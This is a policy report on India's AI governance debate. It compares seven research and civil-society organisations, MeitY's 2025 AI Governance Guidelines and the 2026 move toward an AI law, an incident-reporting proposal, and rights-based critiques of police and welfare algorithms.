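# Indian research institutes, think tanks and civil society groups on AI governance

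## The seven organisations and the government decisions they respond to

India has no law specifically for artificial intelligence (AI). The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on AI policy, relies on older laws, the rules issued under them and, since 5 November 2025, a non-binding national framework called the AI Governance Guidelines. Through 2025 the government said these were enough. In June 2026 MeitY's minister began to say they were not, and by December the ministry was preparing, behind schedule, to consult the public on an AI law.

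Much of the argument about these decisions has come from seven organisations outside the ministry: a university laboratory, a charity that builds software for clinics and farms, two foreign-policy think tanks, and three smaller groups that study or contest digital technology's effects on people.

| Organisation | What it is | Money | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) | Research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, a public university; opened 2023 | Corporate members; Google joined at the launch with US$1 million | Technical research on fairness and explainability; policy papers |
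| Wadhwani AI | Non-profit institute; opened 2018 | The brothers Romesh and Sunil Wadhwani, with grants from donors such as Google.org | Builds AI tools for health, farming and education, largely with government partners |
| Carnegie India | New Delhi centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank; opened 2016 | Foundations, companies, governments and individuals | Policy essays; a yearly technology summit with India's foreign ministry |
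| Observer Research Foundation (ORF) | New Delhi think tank; opened 1990 | Reliance Industries from the early years; later also other companies, foundations and governments | Commentary on technology and geopolitics; hosts the Raisina Dialogue with the foreign ministry |
| Digital Futures Lab | Research group in Goa; opened about 2020 | Project grants from foundations and development agencies | Field studies of AI's social effects |
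| Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) | Non-profit research body in Bengaluru; opened 2008 | Early core support from the Kusuma Trust; project grants | Research on privacy, digital identity and AI in public services |
| Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) | Digital-rights advocacy group in New Delhi; opened 2016 | Donations from people and organisations in India | Litigation, information requests and campaigns, notably on facial recognition |

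Several of these organisations receive corporate funding. Google has supported CeRAI and Wadhwani AI, and Reliance, which has long funded ORF, now has its own AI business. This funding is relevant when a think tank argues for light regulation, though it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

### Shared people and ties to the state

Balaraman Ravindran, the computer scientist who heads CeRAI, is the clearest tie between these groups and the government. He chaired the committee that drafted the AI Governance Guidelines, according to the official release, *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (Press Information Bureau, 2025). He had also sat on the earlier subcommittee whose draft went out for public comment. Abhishek Singh, the MeitY official who runs the government's IndiaAI Mission, described the drafting committee as a second body that reviewed the public's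 comments and refined the text. But three of its members (Ravindran, Debjani Ghosh and Sharad Sharma) had served on the earlier subcommittee, so they were reviewing criticism of their own work.

Amlan Mohanty, a technology lawyer who has written for both Carnegie India and CeRAI, was another member. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives his affiliation as NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. It lists eight of the eleven members with a post, fellowship or advisory role in a government body. The other three are Ravindran, Rahul Matthan of the law firm Trilegal, and Sharma, who co-founded iSPIRT, a volunteer group that promotes India's public digital systems. The document names no one as a representative of CIS, IFF, ORF or Digital Futures Lab.

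The seven don't divide neatly into insiders and outsiders. Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, is also an associate research fellow at CeRAI. The Wadhwani School of Data Science and AI hosts CeRAI. Sunil Wadhwani, an IIT Madras graduate, endowed the school in 2024, six years after he and his brother founded Wadhwani AI. CeRAI and Wadhwani AI therefore both owe a good deal to one family, though they look independent of each other on paper. A shared benefactor is a weaker tie than a shared author or committee member, because a gift to a school gives the donor no obvious say over what one of its centres publishes.

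### The draft of January 2025

The process began in 2023, when the government formed an advisory group on AI under its Principal Scientific Adviser. That group created a subcommittee on governance, and in January 2025 MeitY published the subcommittee's draft "Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development" (below, the 2025 subcommittee report). MeitY gave the public until 27 January to comment, then extended the deadline by a month.

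The subcommittee proposed a standing committee of ministries to coordinate AI policy, advised by a technical secretariat. The secretariat would keep an AI incident database to record reports of harm or failure caused by AI systems in use. The subcommittee also wanted the government to seek voluntary commitments from industry, such as publishing test results or commissioning audits. BOOM's *MeitY Unveils India's AI Governance Guidelines*, a news account of the final text, described the draft as promoting self-regulation. That fairly summarises the draft's leaning, although the subcommittee also asked for a review of gaps in existing law.

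Government bodies, universities, think tanks, companies, industry associations and individuals sent more than 2,500 submissions. The annex to the Guidelines that reports this figure does not tally what respondents asked for, so readers cannot tell from it how many wanted binding rules or how closely the final text followed what most respondents wanted.

### What the AI Governance Guidelines contain

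MeitY formed the drafting committee in July 2025 and published the result on 5 November. (Some later accounts date the release to the AI Impact Summit of February 2026, where the government presented the framework again.) The text opens with seven principles, which the committee called Sutras and adapted from a report on AI in finance that a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, had produced that August:

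- trust is the foundation
- people first
- innovation over restraint
- fairness and equity
- accountability
- understandable by design
- safety, resilience and sustainability

Most of these would fit any country's AI policy. "Innovation over restraint" is the distinctive one, though its wording is milder than its title. The committee wrote that, "all other things being equal", responsible innovation should come ahead of caution. Read literally, this preference does not apply where a regulator has good evidence of serious harm, because other things are then not equal. At the end of the document, the committee favours innovation more strongly, advising regulators to avoid licensing and mandatory approvals unless they are necessary and to prefer the least burdensome instrument that will work.

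Ravindran and colleagues concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", given "the current assessment of risks". They proposed that each sector's regulator govern the uses of AI, rather than the underlying technology. They pointed out that the Information Technology Act of 2000 (the IT Act) and the criminal code can already be used against someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake, a realistic fake image or recording. The data protection act of 2023 covers the use of personal data without consent to train a model.

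The committee also found gaps, some of them large. The IT Act gives legal immunity to an "intermediary", a service that carries other people's content, provided the service does not initiate or modify what it transmits. A chatbot composes its output, so the committee thought the immunity would probably not cover many generative systems, and it asked for an amendment to settle who is liable. Copyright law allows only narrow exceptions for private use and research, which may not cover commercial AI training. The committee also wanted a review of the law against prenatal sex selection, because a model that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus.

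For risks that no existing law clearly covers, the committee relied mainly on voluntary commitments. Firms that made them might get government endorsement, technical help or access to a regulatory sandbox (a supervised trial with some relief from legal liability). Publicity and peer pressure would replace penalties. The committee wrote that regulators might later make some voluntary measures mandatory as the industry matured, and that MeitY might publish a schedule for compliance within nine to twelve months.

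High-risk uses of AI were to carry additional safeguards. In this debate, "high-risk" means uses that can seriously affect a person's rights, safety or livelihood, such as policing or welfare decisions. The committee mentioned health and finance as sensitive sectors but did not define "high-risk" in its glossary, and it left the classification of uses by risk to a future India-specific framework. Almost any dispute over who should have which duties depends on that classification.

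Alongside promises from firms, the committee favoured a techno-legal approach, which means building legal requirements into the technical design of a system as well as enforcing them from outside. The idea comes from India's experience with digital public infrastructure, shared state-backed systems such as the Aadhaar identity scheme and the UPI payment network. The committee's worked example was DEPA, a consent system first used in finance. It records a person's permission to share data as a digital token, and data moves only where a token allows it. Applied to AI training, such a system could make the use of personal data easier to audit. The committee conceded that such privacy technology can lower a model's performance and does little to govern what the model does after training. For example, a welfare office could not use consent tokens to check whether its fraud detector had wrongly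 cut off a widow's pension.

Three institutions were to coordinate this work. An AI Governance Group of ministries and regulators, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser, would set policy. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise it, and the IndiaAI Safety Institute, a government-backed network for research, testing and standards, would supply technical evidence. Sector regulators would still handle enforcement. The action plan's short-term steps were to set up these bodies and analyse gaps in the law. Legal amendments and a working incident database would follow in the medium term, and new laws in the long term.

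The government defended this position in parliament a few weeks later, telling the upper house on 19 December 2025 that no single law across sectors was needed at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). In a statement that month, the government's press office claimed that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems" (Press Information Bureau, 2025). That overstates what the Guidelines can do, because they are non-binding and only the laws behind them can forbid anything.

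### The turn towards a law in 2026

In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi and introduced its first binding rules aimed at AI output, amending the existing IT rules to cover "synthetically generated information", the legal term for realistic AI-made or AI-altered audio and images. In April the government set up the coordinating body that the Guidelines had proposed, called the AI Governance and Economic Group. MeitY's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, chairs its expert committee. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists Ravindran and three industry associations among the committee's members. Ravindran has therefore had a part in the first draft and the final Guidelines, and now sits on the committee advising on what comes next.

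The government's position shifted soon afterwards. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY, told the Press Trust of India on 9 June that "there is a requirement for a new law", because the world of AI differs so much from that of 2000, when parliament passed the IT Act. He still wanted to balance innovation and regulation, according to Rediff's *India May Need New Legal Framework For AI, Says Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026), which carried the interview. The privacy specialist Shivangi Nadkarni (2026) wrote in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that the remark seemed to contradict the earlier stance, but added that the government might include AI provisions in its long-planned overhaul of the IT Act.

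On 3 July Krishnan went further, saying that existing provisions had dealt with the first concerns about AI but that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation" (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026). He was speaking at a cybersecurity event, and the setting may matter. *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) reports that he also raised a practical concern about three Chinese apps that people had misused to switch off electric rickshaws remotely. On 9 July he said that MeitY would open discussions with interested groups and start drafting, according to a later *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026). This was eight months after the committee had placed new laws in the last stage of its plan.

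It is harder to establish why the change came when it did. One likely influence is the growth of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Nadkarni noted that in early June the Reserve Bank gave banks until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of the cyber risks these models pose. Krishnan cited the United States in IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026), saying it had been the loudest opponent of regulation and was now controlling access to certain frontier models. Nearly every official statement also mentions deepfakes, but the government had already made rules on those, so they explain the timing less well.

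The change is also smaller than the headlines suggest. The drafting committee had based its finding on the risks in 2025, which left room for a different answer later. But it set no test for when the answer should change, and the national incident database that might have supplied the evidence was something it had only planned. On 23 October Vaishnaw said that the risks had crossed a "threshold" that required legislation, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). EconoTimes observed that he did not say what had prompted the change. Without a stated threshold, a critic who wanted a law in 2025 and an official who rejected one can both claim that events have proved them right.

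The government has disclosed only an outline of the law's content. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days, which would form the basis for regulation. He said that safety would be its most important concern, that it would also cover deepfakes, skills and inclusion, and that industry would have to take primary responsibility for tackling the risks, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) also reports that he repeated that legislation alone could not govern AI and that India needed a techno-legal solution. The prospect of a law has therefore not displaced the ideas in the Guidelines. The paper could propose a fairly limited statute that relies on technical standards and company compliance, or it could equally settle the liability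 questions that the committee left open. When asked in parliament that summer whether chatbots count as intermediaries, a junior minister had answered that it depends on the service and what it does.

The 30 days ended on 7 November without a consultation paper. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the ministry's explanation and put the delay in the context of worldwide concern about AI and encryption.

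## The case for existing laws and voluntary commitments

Mohanty and Sahu (2024), two researchers at Carnegie India, argued in *India's Advance on AI Regulation* that India should apply its existing laws, ask firms for voluntary commitments, and write new rules where evidence showed that these were not enough. The paper set out much of the reasoning behind the AI Governance Guidelines, which MeitY published a year later. Amlan Mohanty later joined the committee that drafted the Guidelines, so their similarity to the paper is not independent support for either text. Carnegie India takes no institutional positions, so the paper's argument is the authors' own.

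### Why wait for evidence of harm

A government can regulate too late and leave people exposed to harm, or too early and lose benefits without ever seeing them. Preferring "innovation over restraint", as the Guidelines later put it, means judging that regulating too early would hurt India more. Mohanty and Sahu cited two forecasts of the potential gains. The government expected AI to add nearly $500 billion to national output by 2025, and a report commissioned by Google put the value of adoption at 33.8 trillion rupees by 2030. Both forecasts come from parties that want adoption, and neither estimates how much of the gain would be lost if India passed a law.

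There is less evidence on the cost of regulation. Nobody had estimated what an AI law would cost an Indian business, so Mohanty and Sahu used the European Commission's estimate for the EU's AI Act, €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion. They conceded that this is a small fraction of the EU economy (at most about 0.02% of a year's output). Indian founders seemed to worry more about officials with wide discretion to impose fines.

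A better argument is that the state may lack the capacity to enforce anything new. The people Mohanty and Sahu interviewed complained of officials' weak technical expertise, late guidance, limited investigative powers, inconsistent enforcement and poor channels for complaints. A new statute would not fix any of these problems by itself. In March 2024 the government told companies to get its permission before deploying certain AI models, then withdrew the instruction after sharp criticism, and one official blamed another agency for issuing it. But a state that cannot enforce a new law will also struggle to enforce existing laws against AI systems. Mohanty and Sahu accepted part of this point, since they wanted a safety institute and either more resources for MeitY or a separate regulator.

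How much existing laws cover is also open to dispute. Mohanty and Sahu listed four statutes for discrimination by hiring software, which protect disabled people, transgender people, women's pay and employment, and Dalit and tribal communities. None deals with religious discrimination, so an applicant whom a model marked down for a Muslim name would have to seek a remedy under another law. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, found a similar gap in telecoms, where biased or unpredictable AI falls outside cybersecurity and data protection rules. Agarwal works for the government's telecoms department.

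### Whom Mohanty and Sahu consulted

Mohanty and Sahu interviewed seventeen senior officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars, and drew on several months of public and private discussions. They kept the interviewees anonymous and did not say how many came from each group.

Officials disagreed. MeitY favoured a light touch, while a member of the Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council had called in print for "proactive regulatory intervention". Another official who worked on AI policy thought MeitY was "not doing enough". No industry interviewee supported a standalone AI law. Most of the industry preferred self-regulation, with specific rules for high-risk uses, although Microsoft had publicly advocated new laws for highly capable models.

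Most civil society interviewees also opposed a comprehensive law for now. But the academics among them thought existing laws were ill-equipped to deal with some new risks, and one activist wanted immediate action on the government's use of AI, including facial recognition. Lawyers were divided into two camps, one of which wanted a separate AI law.

Mohanty and Sahu concluded that there was "broad agreement" across all three sectors that India did not need a comprehensive AI law yet. This is weaker evidence against new binding rules than it seems, because someone can oppose a single statute for all AI and still want binding rules on police algorithms. Several interviewees held roughly that view. The sample was also small, and readers cannot check whether it was balanced.

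### The seven-step roadmap

From these interviews and their own analysis, Mohanty and Sahu drew up a plan:

1. Study AI's uses, benefits and risks in each sector.
2. Classify risks by evidence of harm in India, starting with malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risk and loss of control.
3. Find the gaps in existing law.
4. Encourage voluntary commitments on safety testing, misinformation, privacy and security.
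5. Give the government legal powers to step in when markets fail.
6. Let sector regulators lead, with MeitY setting baseline requirements and the Prime Minister's Office or the National Security Council Secretariat coordinating.
7. Consult a wider range of experts.

Along with the search for gaps, Mohanty and Sahu propose a test for when new rules are justified. Where there is no evidence of harm, or existing law or industrial policy can deal with the problem, the government should add no new rules. They put job losses and superintelligence in this category. Where laws apply but it is unclear who is liable, as with deepfakes, the government should clarify or amend them. They reserve new rules for market failures and consumer protection, and their examples include compensation for the misuse of AI, a right to object to automated decisions, and transparency duties for certain systems.

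Step five makes the roadmap more open to legislation than its conclusion suggests. It would let the government create rights for citizens, or impose duties such as audits and human oversight on any class of firm, once there was evidence of market failure. Parliament would presumably have to pass a law granting these powers. Officials could then act quickly, but they would also decide what counts as a market failure, so founders who fear official discretion might prefer fixed duties.

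Mohanty and Sahu recommended self-regulation "at least for the next six to twelve months". Many of their experts called for co-regulation, in which the government develops or endorses standards with industry. Mohanty and Sahu rejected this for now because the Indian government had turned down several co-regulation proposals from online gaming companies and left that industry without settled rules.

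### Making voluntary commitments work

A second paper, Mohanty's *Making AI Self-Regulation Work* (2025), examined whether firms would keep voluntary promises. He wrote it for CeRAI after interviewing more than a dozen experts, again anonymously. The centre launched it that April with a speech by Abhishek Singh of MeitY and a roundtable on commitments for India, according to CeRAI's *Making AI Self-Regulation Work in India*. Mohanty, who once led public policy for Google in India, disclosed that he consulted for organisations that could benefit from the findings.

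He defined self-regulation strictly, as commitments that firms join freely, that courts cannot enforce, and that carry no penalties beyond measures such as expulsion from an industry body. The experts agreed that it was generally useful but on little else. Some wanted to confine it to low-risk uses, where mistakes would do less damage. Others wanted it for high-risk uses too, because firms there have more reputation to lose and regulators could learn which binding rules they needed. Officials expected companies to adapt global principles to Indian conditions, for instance by testing for caste bias. Companies complained of "commitment fatigue" from meeting different requests in every country. Civil society experts mostly wanted binding rules alongside the voluntary ones.

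Mohanty accepted that self-regulation was unlikely to work without incentives, and proposed four kinds:

- **Financial:** the government could write voluntary commitments into public contracts and attach them to IndiaAI Mission grants. Investors could offer cloud credits to start-ups that sign.
- **Regulatory:** firms that adopt the commitments could enter regulatory sandboxes, and the government could guarantee intellectual property protection for what they disclose.
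- **Technical:** simple software tools would make the commitments cheaper for small firms to follow.
- **Reputational:** firms could advertise their participation to earn customers' trust.

To check that firms kept their commitments, he suggested transparency reports, certification by independent auditors, monitoring by competitors and civil society, and hearings before regulators or members of parliament.

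The financial incentive is probably the most powerful, but it would affect companies unevenly. A company that depends on government contracts would have little choice about joining, which barely fits Mohanty's own definition of "voluntary", while a foreign chatbot maker with no such contracts could ignore the offer. His evidence for the incentives comes from interviews and secondary research, not from measured changes in what firms did. In the earlier Carnegie India paper, Mohanty and Sahu counted digital advertising as a success for Indian self-regulation, but some executives told them that a recent industry attempt at generative AI guidelines had failed.

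In the 2024 paper, Mohanty treated self-regulation as a starting point, but in 2025 he called it a comprehensive approach in itself rather than a precursor to binding rules. He still wrote that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would "likely require binding rules". He also reported a tacit understanding that the government would legislate if voluntary efforts failed. That threat may do more to make firms keep their commitments than any of the four incentives.

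### CeRAI's plan for reporting incidents

An approach based on waiting for evidence needs a way to collect it. *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025) proposed one in October 2025, a month before the Guidelines appeared. It defines an incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be physical, financial or psychological, or affect constitutional rights, infrastructure or national security.

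Developers and deployers of high-risk systems would have to report incidents, and those with lower-risk systems could do so voluntarily. Citizens, journalists and civil society groups could report through a website or WhatsApp in regional languages, and a trusted circle of specialists and whistleblowers would have its own channel. Reports would go to a national body, which Raju and Ravindran described as an ombudsman. This body would run a federated AI incident database, a central system that can draw on separate regional and sector databases.

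Suppose that a lending app in Madurai updates the model that approves small loans. The new version treats a shared phone number as a sign of fraud, and so it rejects many women who share a phone with their husbands. One of them, a vegetable seller, tells her savings group, whose organiser notices that several members have had the same refusal. The case would go through six steps:

1. **Identification.** The organiser suspects an automated decision. This is a fragile step, because people often do not know that a model was involved.
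2. **Reporting.** She sends a WhatsApp message in Tamil. She needs no documentary proof. The lender must report too, but only if credit scoring counts as high-risk, and India has no official classification that settles this.
3. **Assessment.** An analyst checks the complaint and grades it by such things as the number of people affected and how fast the problem is spreading. The analyst has no direct access to the model's logs and must ask the lender for them.
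4. **Publication.** An editor removes the names of the women and the lender, then adds the case to the database. The lender and the Reserve Bank receive a summary.
5. **Response.** The lender posts an alert on its website, restores the old model and reports what it has done. The Reserve Bank could fine it or order it to withdraw the system.
6. **Resolution.** The national team reviews the lender's response and updates the record. If the seller still has no remedy, she can take her complaint from the lender to the national level.

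Such cases could lead to new rules through a quarterly review. If experts found the same fault at several lenders, they could recommend that the Reserve Bank require firms to test for it. Raju and Ravindran expected the database to begin by collecting reports, then monitor incidents, and eventually act as a regulator.

Much of this remains unsettled, including the deadlines, which are still placeholders. The body would acknowledge a report within "N" days, and the lender would post its alert within "M" days and submit its full response within "M+K". Raju and Ravindran suggested using existing time limits where possible, such as 72 hours for a personal data breach. The lender might also face duplicate paperwork, since a Reserve Bank committee's sample form, RBI's *AI Incident Reporting Form* (2025), already includes a box for credit decisions.

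Two design choices are harder to defend. The ombudsman is supposed to be independent, but its board would sit under the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that promotes AI, and would keep a register of the government's own AI systems. Removing firms' names from the database may encourage them to report candidly, but it weakens the reputational pressure that Mohanty's plan relies on. The alert on the lender's website only partly makes up for that.

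The framework would also be mandatory, since Raju and Ravindran asked for legislation requiring all AI providers to disclose risks and incidents. CeRAI has therefore published both a defence of self-regulation and a proposal for compulsory reporting. The two are compatible if the required reports provide the facts needed to judge voluntary promises.

### Does an incident database act too late?

Before CeRAI's framework existed, CIS had raised an objection to the incident database proposed in the 2025 subcommittee report. *The Centre for Internet and Society’s comments and recommendations* (Mohandas, Sengupta and Sinha, 2025) called the database "post-facto", because by the time an incident is entered, the risk has already become a harm. CIS wanted risk assessments before deployment. It also doubted that public bodies, which often buy AI systems rather than build them, would know enough to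 recognise and report the risks. It suggested starting the database with risks that researchers had already documented, and opening it to civil society.

Raju and Ravindran did not answer CIS directly, but they wrote that it is "neither feasible nor productive" to anticipate and prevent every incident. That is true, but it does not address CIS's objection, because the assessment before deployment that CIS asked for can catch some faults without catching all of them. In the Madurai case, the lender could have compared refusal rates for men and women before releasing the update and might well have found the problem. Raju and Ravindran were closer to CIS on other points, since they would accept reports from citizens and civil society and would collect the results of adversarial tests. Assessors can also use a database to learn what to look for, but it cannot replace an assessment. Waiting for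 recorded harm before making rules means accepting that some people will suffer the harm first.

### Where ORF agrees and differs

ORF's main framework also begins with self-regulation but relies on it much less. *Moving Horizons* (Saran, Nandi and Patil, 2024) builds on responsive regulation, a theory in which regulators start with support and persuasion and turn to harsher sanctions when these fail. Samir Saran is ORF's president, which gives the report more weight than an ordinary staff paper.

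Their framework has four parts. Regulators learn to spot new problems and decide which department should respond. They map each risk, its causes and who is liable. Together with companies, users and academics, they write standards that firms can follow and revise them as the technology changes. Finally, they escalate their response if a firm misbehaves. Depending on how severe the risk is, control can start with the firm itself, pass to industry or professional bodies, then to government regulators, and end with shutting the system down.

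Saran and colleagues shared Carnegie India's concern for innovation and its wariness of rules written for richer countries, but they disagreed with it about non-binding principles, which they called "toothless" in their criticism of global AI ethics. They warned that companies could use the confusion over liability to create their own safe harbour. They also wanted AI products to follow the path of COVID-19 vaccines, from a controlled trial to population-scale testing and only then to sale. Vaccine makers needed a regulator's approval, so the comparison implies that someone could hold an AI product back. This is hard to reconcile with the Guidelines' advice to avoid licensing unless it is necessary. Saran and colleagues did not say which Indian body would have this power or what would trigger each step of the escalation, so a firm could not tell when persuasion would end.

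Nandi (2025) accepted the government's plan to adapt existing laws, but argued that India had overlooked the need for a profession of AI auditors. Her brief, *AI Governance in India*, was written for the National Bureau of Asian Research, a US research organisation. The profession would need auditing standards, trained people and rules on auditors' legal liability. She suggested building on a fairness standard that the telecoms department's engineering centre had issued in 2023. Under her proposal, start-ups and developers would face "mandated institutional and compliance mechanisms", adjusted to their size.

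Mandatory audits and auditor liability would both require binding rules, whereas Mohanty asked only for voluntary audits "where feasible". Regulators could impose these duties sector by sector, so a single AI law would not be necessary.

### What these positions mean for the proposed law

These works all predate Ashwini Vaishnaw's calls for new legislation, which began in June 2026, but they suggest what their authors could accept.

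Mohanty and Sahu set out their position in November 2024 and allowed at most twelve months for self-regulation, a period that ended in the month MeitY published the Guidelines. S. Krishnan's account of the government's change of course fits their sequence. He told The Pioneer in July that the ministry had always said it would look at regulation "when the time is right". A law that let regulators impose duties when there is evidence of harm would match step five of the roadmap, but a wider law might not. For example, the consultation paper is due to cover deepfakes, where Mohanty and Sahu thought that clarifying existing law would largely be enough.

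Their roadmap gives the least guidance on the most advanced models. It lists loss of control as a risk to study but treats existential threats as too remote for immediate regulation. MeitY says developments in these advanced models delayed its consultation paper.

Raju and Ravindran had already asked for legislation on disclosure in their October 2025 framework, and a law with compulsory incident reporting would deliver much of what they wanted. Ravindran can press for such a law as a member of the government's expert committee. Nandi's September 2025 brief is compatible with either a new statute or amendments to existing ones, as long as someone checks what companies do. If industry is to take primary responsibility for the risks, as Vaishnaw wants, the law would have to settle Nandi's question about who pays when an auditor approves a system that later causes harm.

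## The case for binding duties and constitutional rights

IFF and CIS both commented on the 2025 subcommittee report in March 2025, and neither thought voluntary commitments would be enough. IFF wanted a law with duties enforceable against companies and the state. CIS wanted audits, ways for people to seek redress, and a review of what India's regulators could already do before the government added anything new.

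### What IFF wants the law to require

Internet Freedom Foundation (2025) argued that principles such as fairness tend to remain aspirations unless they can be enforced. It asked for legislation to require external audits and algorithmic impact assessments, studies of whom a system might harm and how. High-risk uses such as policing and welfare would carry heavier duties than simple chatbots. The foundation also wanted protection for gig workers, whose apps allocate their jobs and set their pay, and rules against "proxy discrimination". A model that is not given an applicant's caste can still score Dalits lower if it relies on surnames or neighbourhoods.

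IFF based these demands on three articles of the Constitution. Article 14 guarantees equality before the law, Article 19 protects free expression and assembly, and Article 21 protects life and personal liberty, from which the Supreme Court has derived a right to privacy. When the AI Governance Guidelines appeared that November, IFF complained that they referred to fundamental rights only indirectly. Its analysis, which became The Wire's *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights*, warned that officials would treat an unfair system as a failure of "responsible innovation" rather than as potentially unlawful.

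The omission matters less than IFF implied, because the Constitution binds the government whether or not a policy document mentions it. Someone under police surveillance can already petition a High Court. But a court case comes after the harm, and the victim has to know about the system and pay for a lawyer. A statute could set requirements that police must meet before they buy the software. It would also bind private companies more reliably, because constitutional rights have traditionally applied against public bodies, although IFF cited Supreme Court rulings that hold some private actors to constitutional standards.

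IFF wanted the state to meet the highest standard of all, and it listed what the Guidelines lacked:

- a public register of the algorithms used in welfare and policing
- a right to a human alternative in essential services
- an ombudsman or tribunal for harm caused by algorithms
- a legal duty to publish impact assessments and summaries of audits

The case for a register is clearest in Haryana. Some elderly people and widows there lost their pensions because a state database of families wrongly listed them as dead or ineligible, according to *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026), by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate (CSOH, a think tank in Washington) and the Internet Freedom Foundation. With a register, the pensioners could have learned that a database had made the decision and which department ran it, although the records would still have been wrong.

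Freedom-of-information law is a poor substitute for binding duties. CSOH and IFF argued that the data protection act of 2023 had weakened it by barring the release of "personal information", and that officials could use this bar as a pretext for refusing requests. Some systems are outside the law altogether, and IFF gave the example of Digi Yatra, an airport facial recognition scheme run by a private non-profit company.

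IFF also objected that the new governance bodies would all sit within MeitY's "administrative orbit", with no clear power to stop a harmful deployment. This was imprecise, because the Principal Scientific Adviser was to chair one of them, the AI Governance Group. But he also works for the government, so the complaint about independence stands. IFF did credit the Guidelines with setting up concrete institutions and softening the draft's language on marking AI-generated content.

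### Would voluntary measures have become mandatory?

Supporters of the Guidelines can reply that self-regulation was only meant to be a first stage. On IFF's own reading, firms would first adopt voluntary measures, and MeitY would consider making some of them mandatory if they proved inadequate over the next nine to twelve months.

The drafting committee promised less than that. The nine to twelve months were only for a possible compliance schedule, and the committee did not describe them as a trial or say what would count as failure. It tied mandatory measures to the industry's maturity rather than to whether firms kept their promises, and firms could mature while keeping them badly.

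IFF therefore gave the Guidelines too much credit on this point, and correcting that strengthens its case. In November 2026, twelve months after publication, the government was preparing to consult on a law. However, Ashwini Vaishnaw had justified this by the growth in risk, not by any finding about how well firms had kept their commitments.

### Why a rejected job applicant may have no case

The Guidelines' annex lists four statutes that could apply when recruitment software discriminates. CSOH and IFF argued that these statutes are nearly useless unless firms have a duty to disclose what their systems do. Without that disclosure, a Dalit engineer in Pune who applies for forty jobs online and receives forty rejections, several within minutes, might be unable to tell whether software had discriminated.

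A Dalit job applicant may not know that software screened her out, because nothing obliges employers to tell her. If she suspects it, her rejections prove little, since thousands of other people were rejected too. She would need to show that the software rejected Dalit applicants more often than others with similar qualifications, and only the employers and their software suppliers have those figures. A court might order a company to produce them, but she would first have to persuade a lawyer to bring a case based only on suspicion.

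Then she would have to decide whom to sue. The employer could say that it relied on the developer's assurances, and the developer could say that the employer ignored the manual or failed to check the results. CSOH and IFF pointed out that courts would have to settle this without a clear liability regime. The Scheduled Castes and the Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act protects Dalits, but it is a criminal law and so is poorly suited to addressing a statistical pattern that nobody intended.

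A duty to disclose would help at the earlier stages. The employer would have to tell her that it used software, and might have to publish rejection rates for different groups. But measuring caste bias requires recording or estimating applicants' caste, which many would rather keep from an employer. An independent auditor could hold that information separately, which is a practical reason to combine disclosure with the external audits IFF had requested.

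The example is hypothetical, and CSOH and IFF did not cite an Indian applicant who had lost such a case, which weakens it as evidence of how often the problem occurs. But one would also expect few cases if applicants cannot find out what happened to them.

### Police use of facial recognition and prediction

The joint report has more evidence on policing, most of it from journalists and academic researchers. CSOH and IFF did not test any of the systems themselves.

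The Delhi police bought a facial recognition system to help find missing children. In 2019, during protests against a new citizenship law, the Indian Express newspaper revealed that the force's photo datasets included "habitual protesters" and "rowdy elements". The police later used facial recognition to identify suspects in the 2020 Delhi riots. Officers in Hyderabad reportedly photographed people in public without their consent to compare the photos with criminal databases. Lucknow has installed more than a thousand cameras that are supposed to alert the police to signs of distress, such as a wave for help.

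These cases show that police forces have put the technology to new uses without asking a judge or an independent body. They are weaker evidence of how often it misidentifies people. CSOH and IFF wrote that the limited data available showed high error rates, but a national estimate would require figures that the police don't publish.

The best evidence on predictive policing comes from Delhi's Crime Mapping Analytics and Predictive System, which combines satellite images, police records and hotline calls to predict where crime will occur. A researcher who studied it between 2017 and 2019 found that the data reflected existing biases of caste, religion, gender and class. Officers record more offences in the places they patrol most, so the software marks those places as hotspots and the force sends more patrols, which then record more offences.

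This kind of fieldwork can explain how bias gets into a system, because the researcher watches officers enter and use the data. It cannot show how many extra stops or arrests followed, or whether the system still works the same way in 2026. For newer projects in Andhra Pradesh, Odisha and Maharashtra, CSOH and IFF relied largely on official announcements and foreign studies of similar tools.

A language tool in Maharashtra is a clearer warning. The state's chief minister, Devendra Fadnavis, announced that the tool would analyse speech to help police screen for Bangladeshi immigrants and Rohingya refugees. He said it was 60% accurate and promised 100% within months. Linguists doubt that any tool could screen people this way, because people on both sides of the border speak overlapping dialects of Bengali.

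In a hypothetical case where the police screened 1,000 Bengali speakers, 50 of them undocumented immigrants, and the tool was right 60% of the time for both groups, it would flag 30 of the immigrants and 380 of the other people. More than nine in ten of those flagged would be flagged wrongly. Officers could check each case before acting, but the joint report also describes the deportation of Bengali-speaking Muslim citizens without due process, so this safeguard looks weak.

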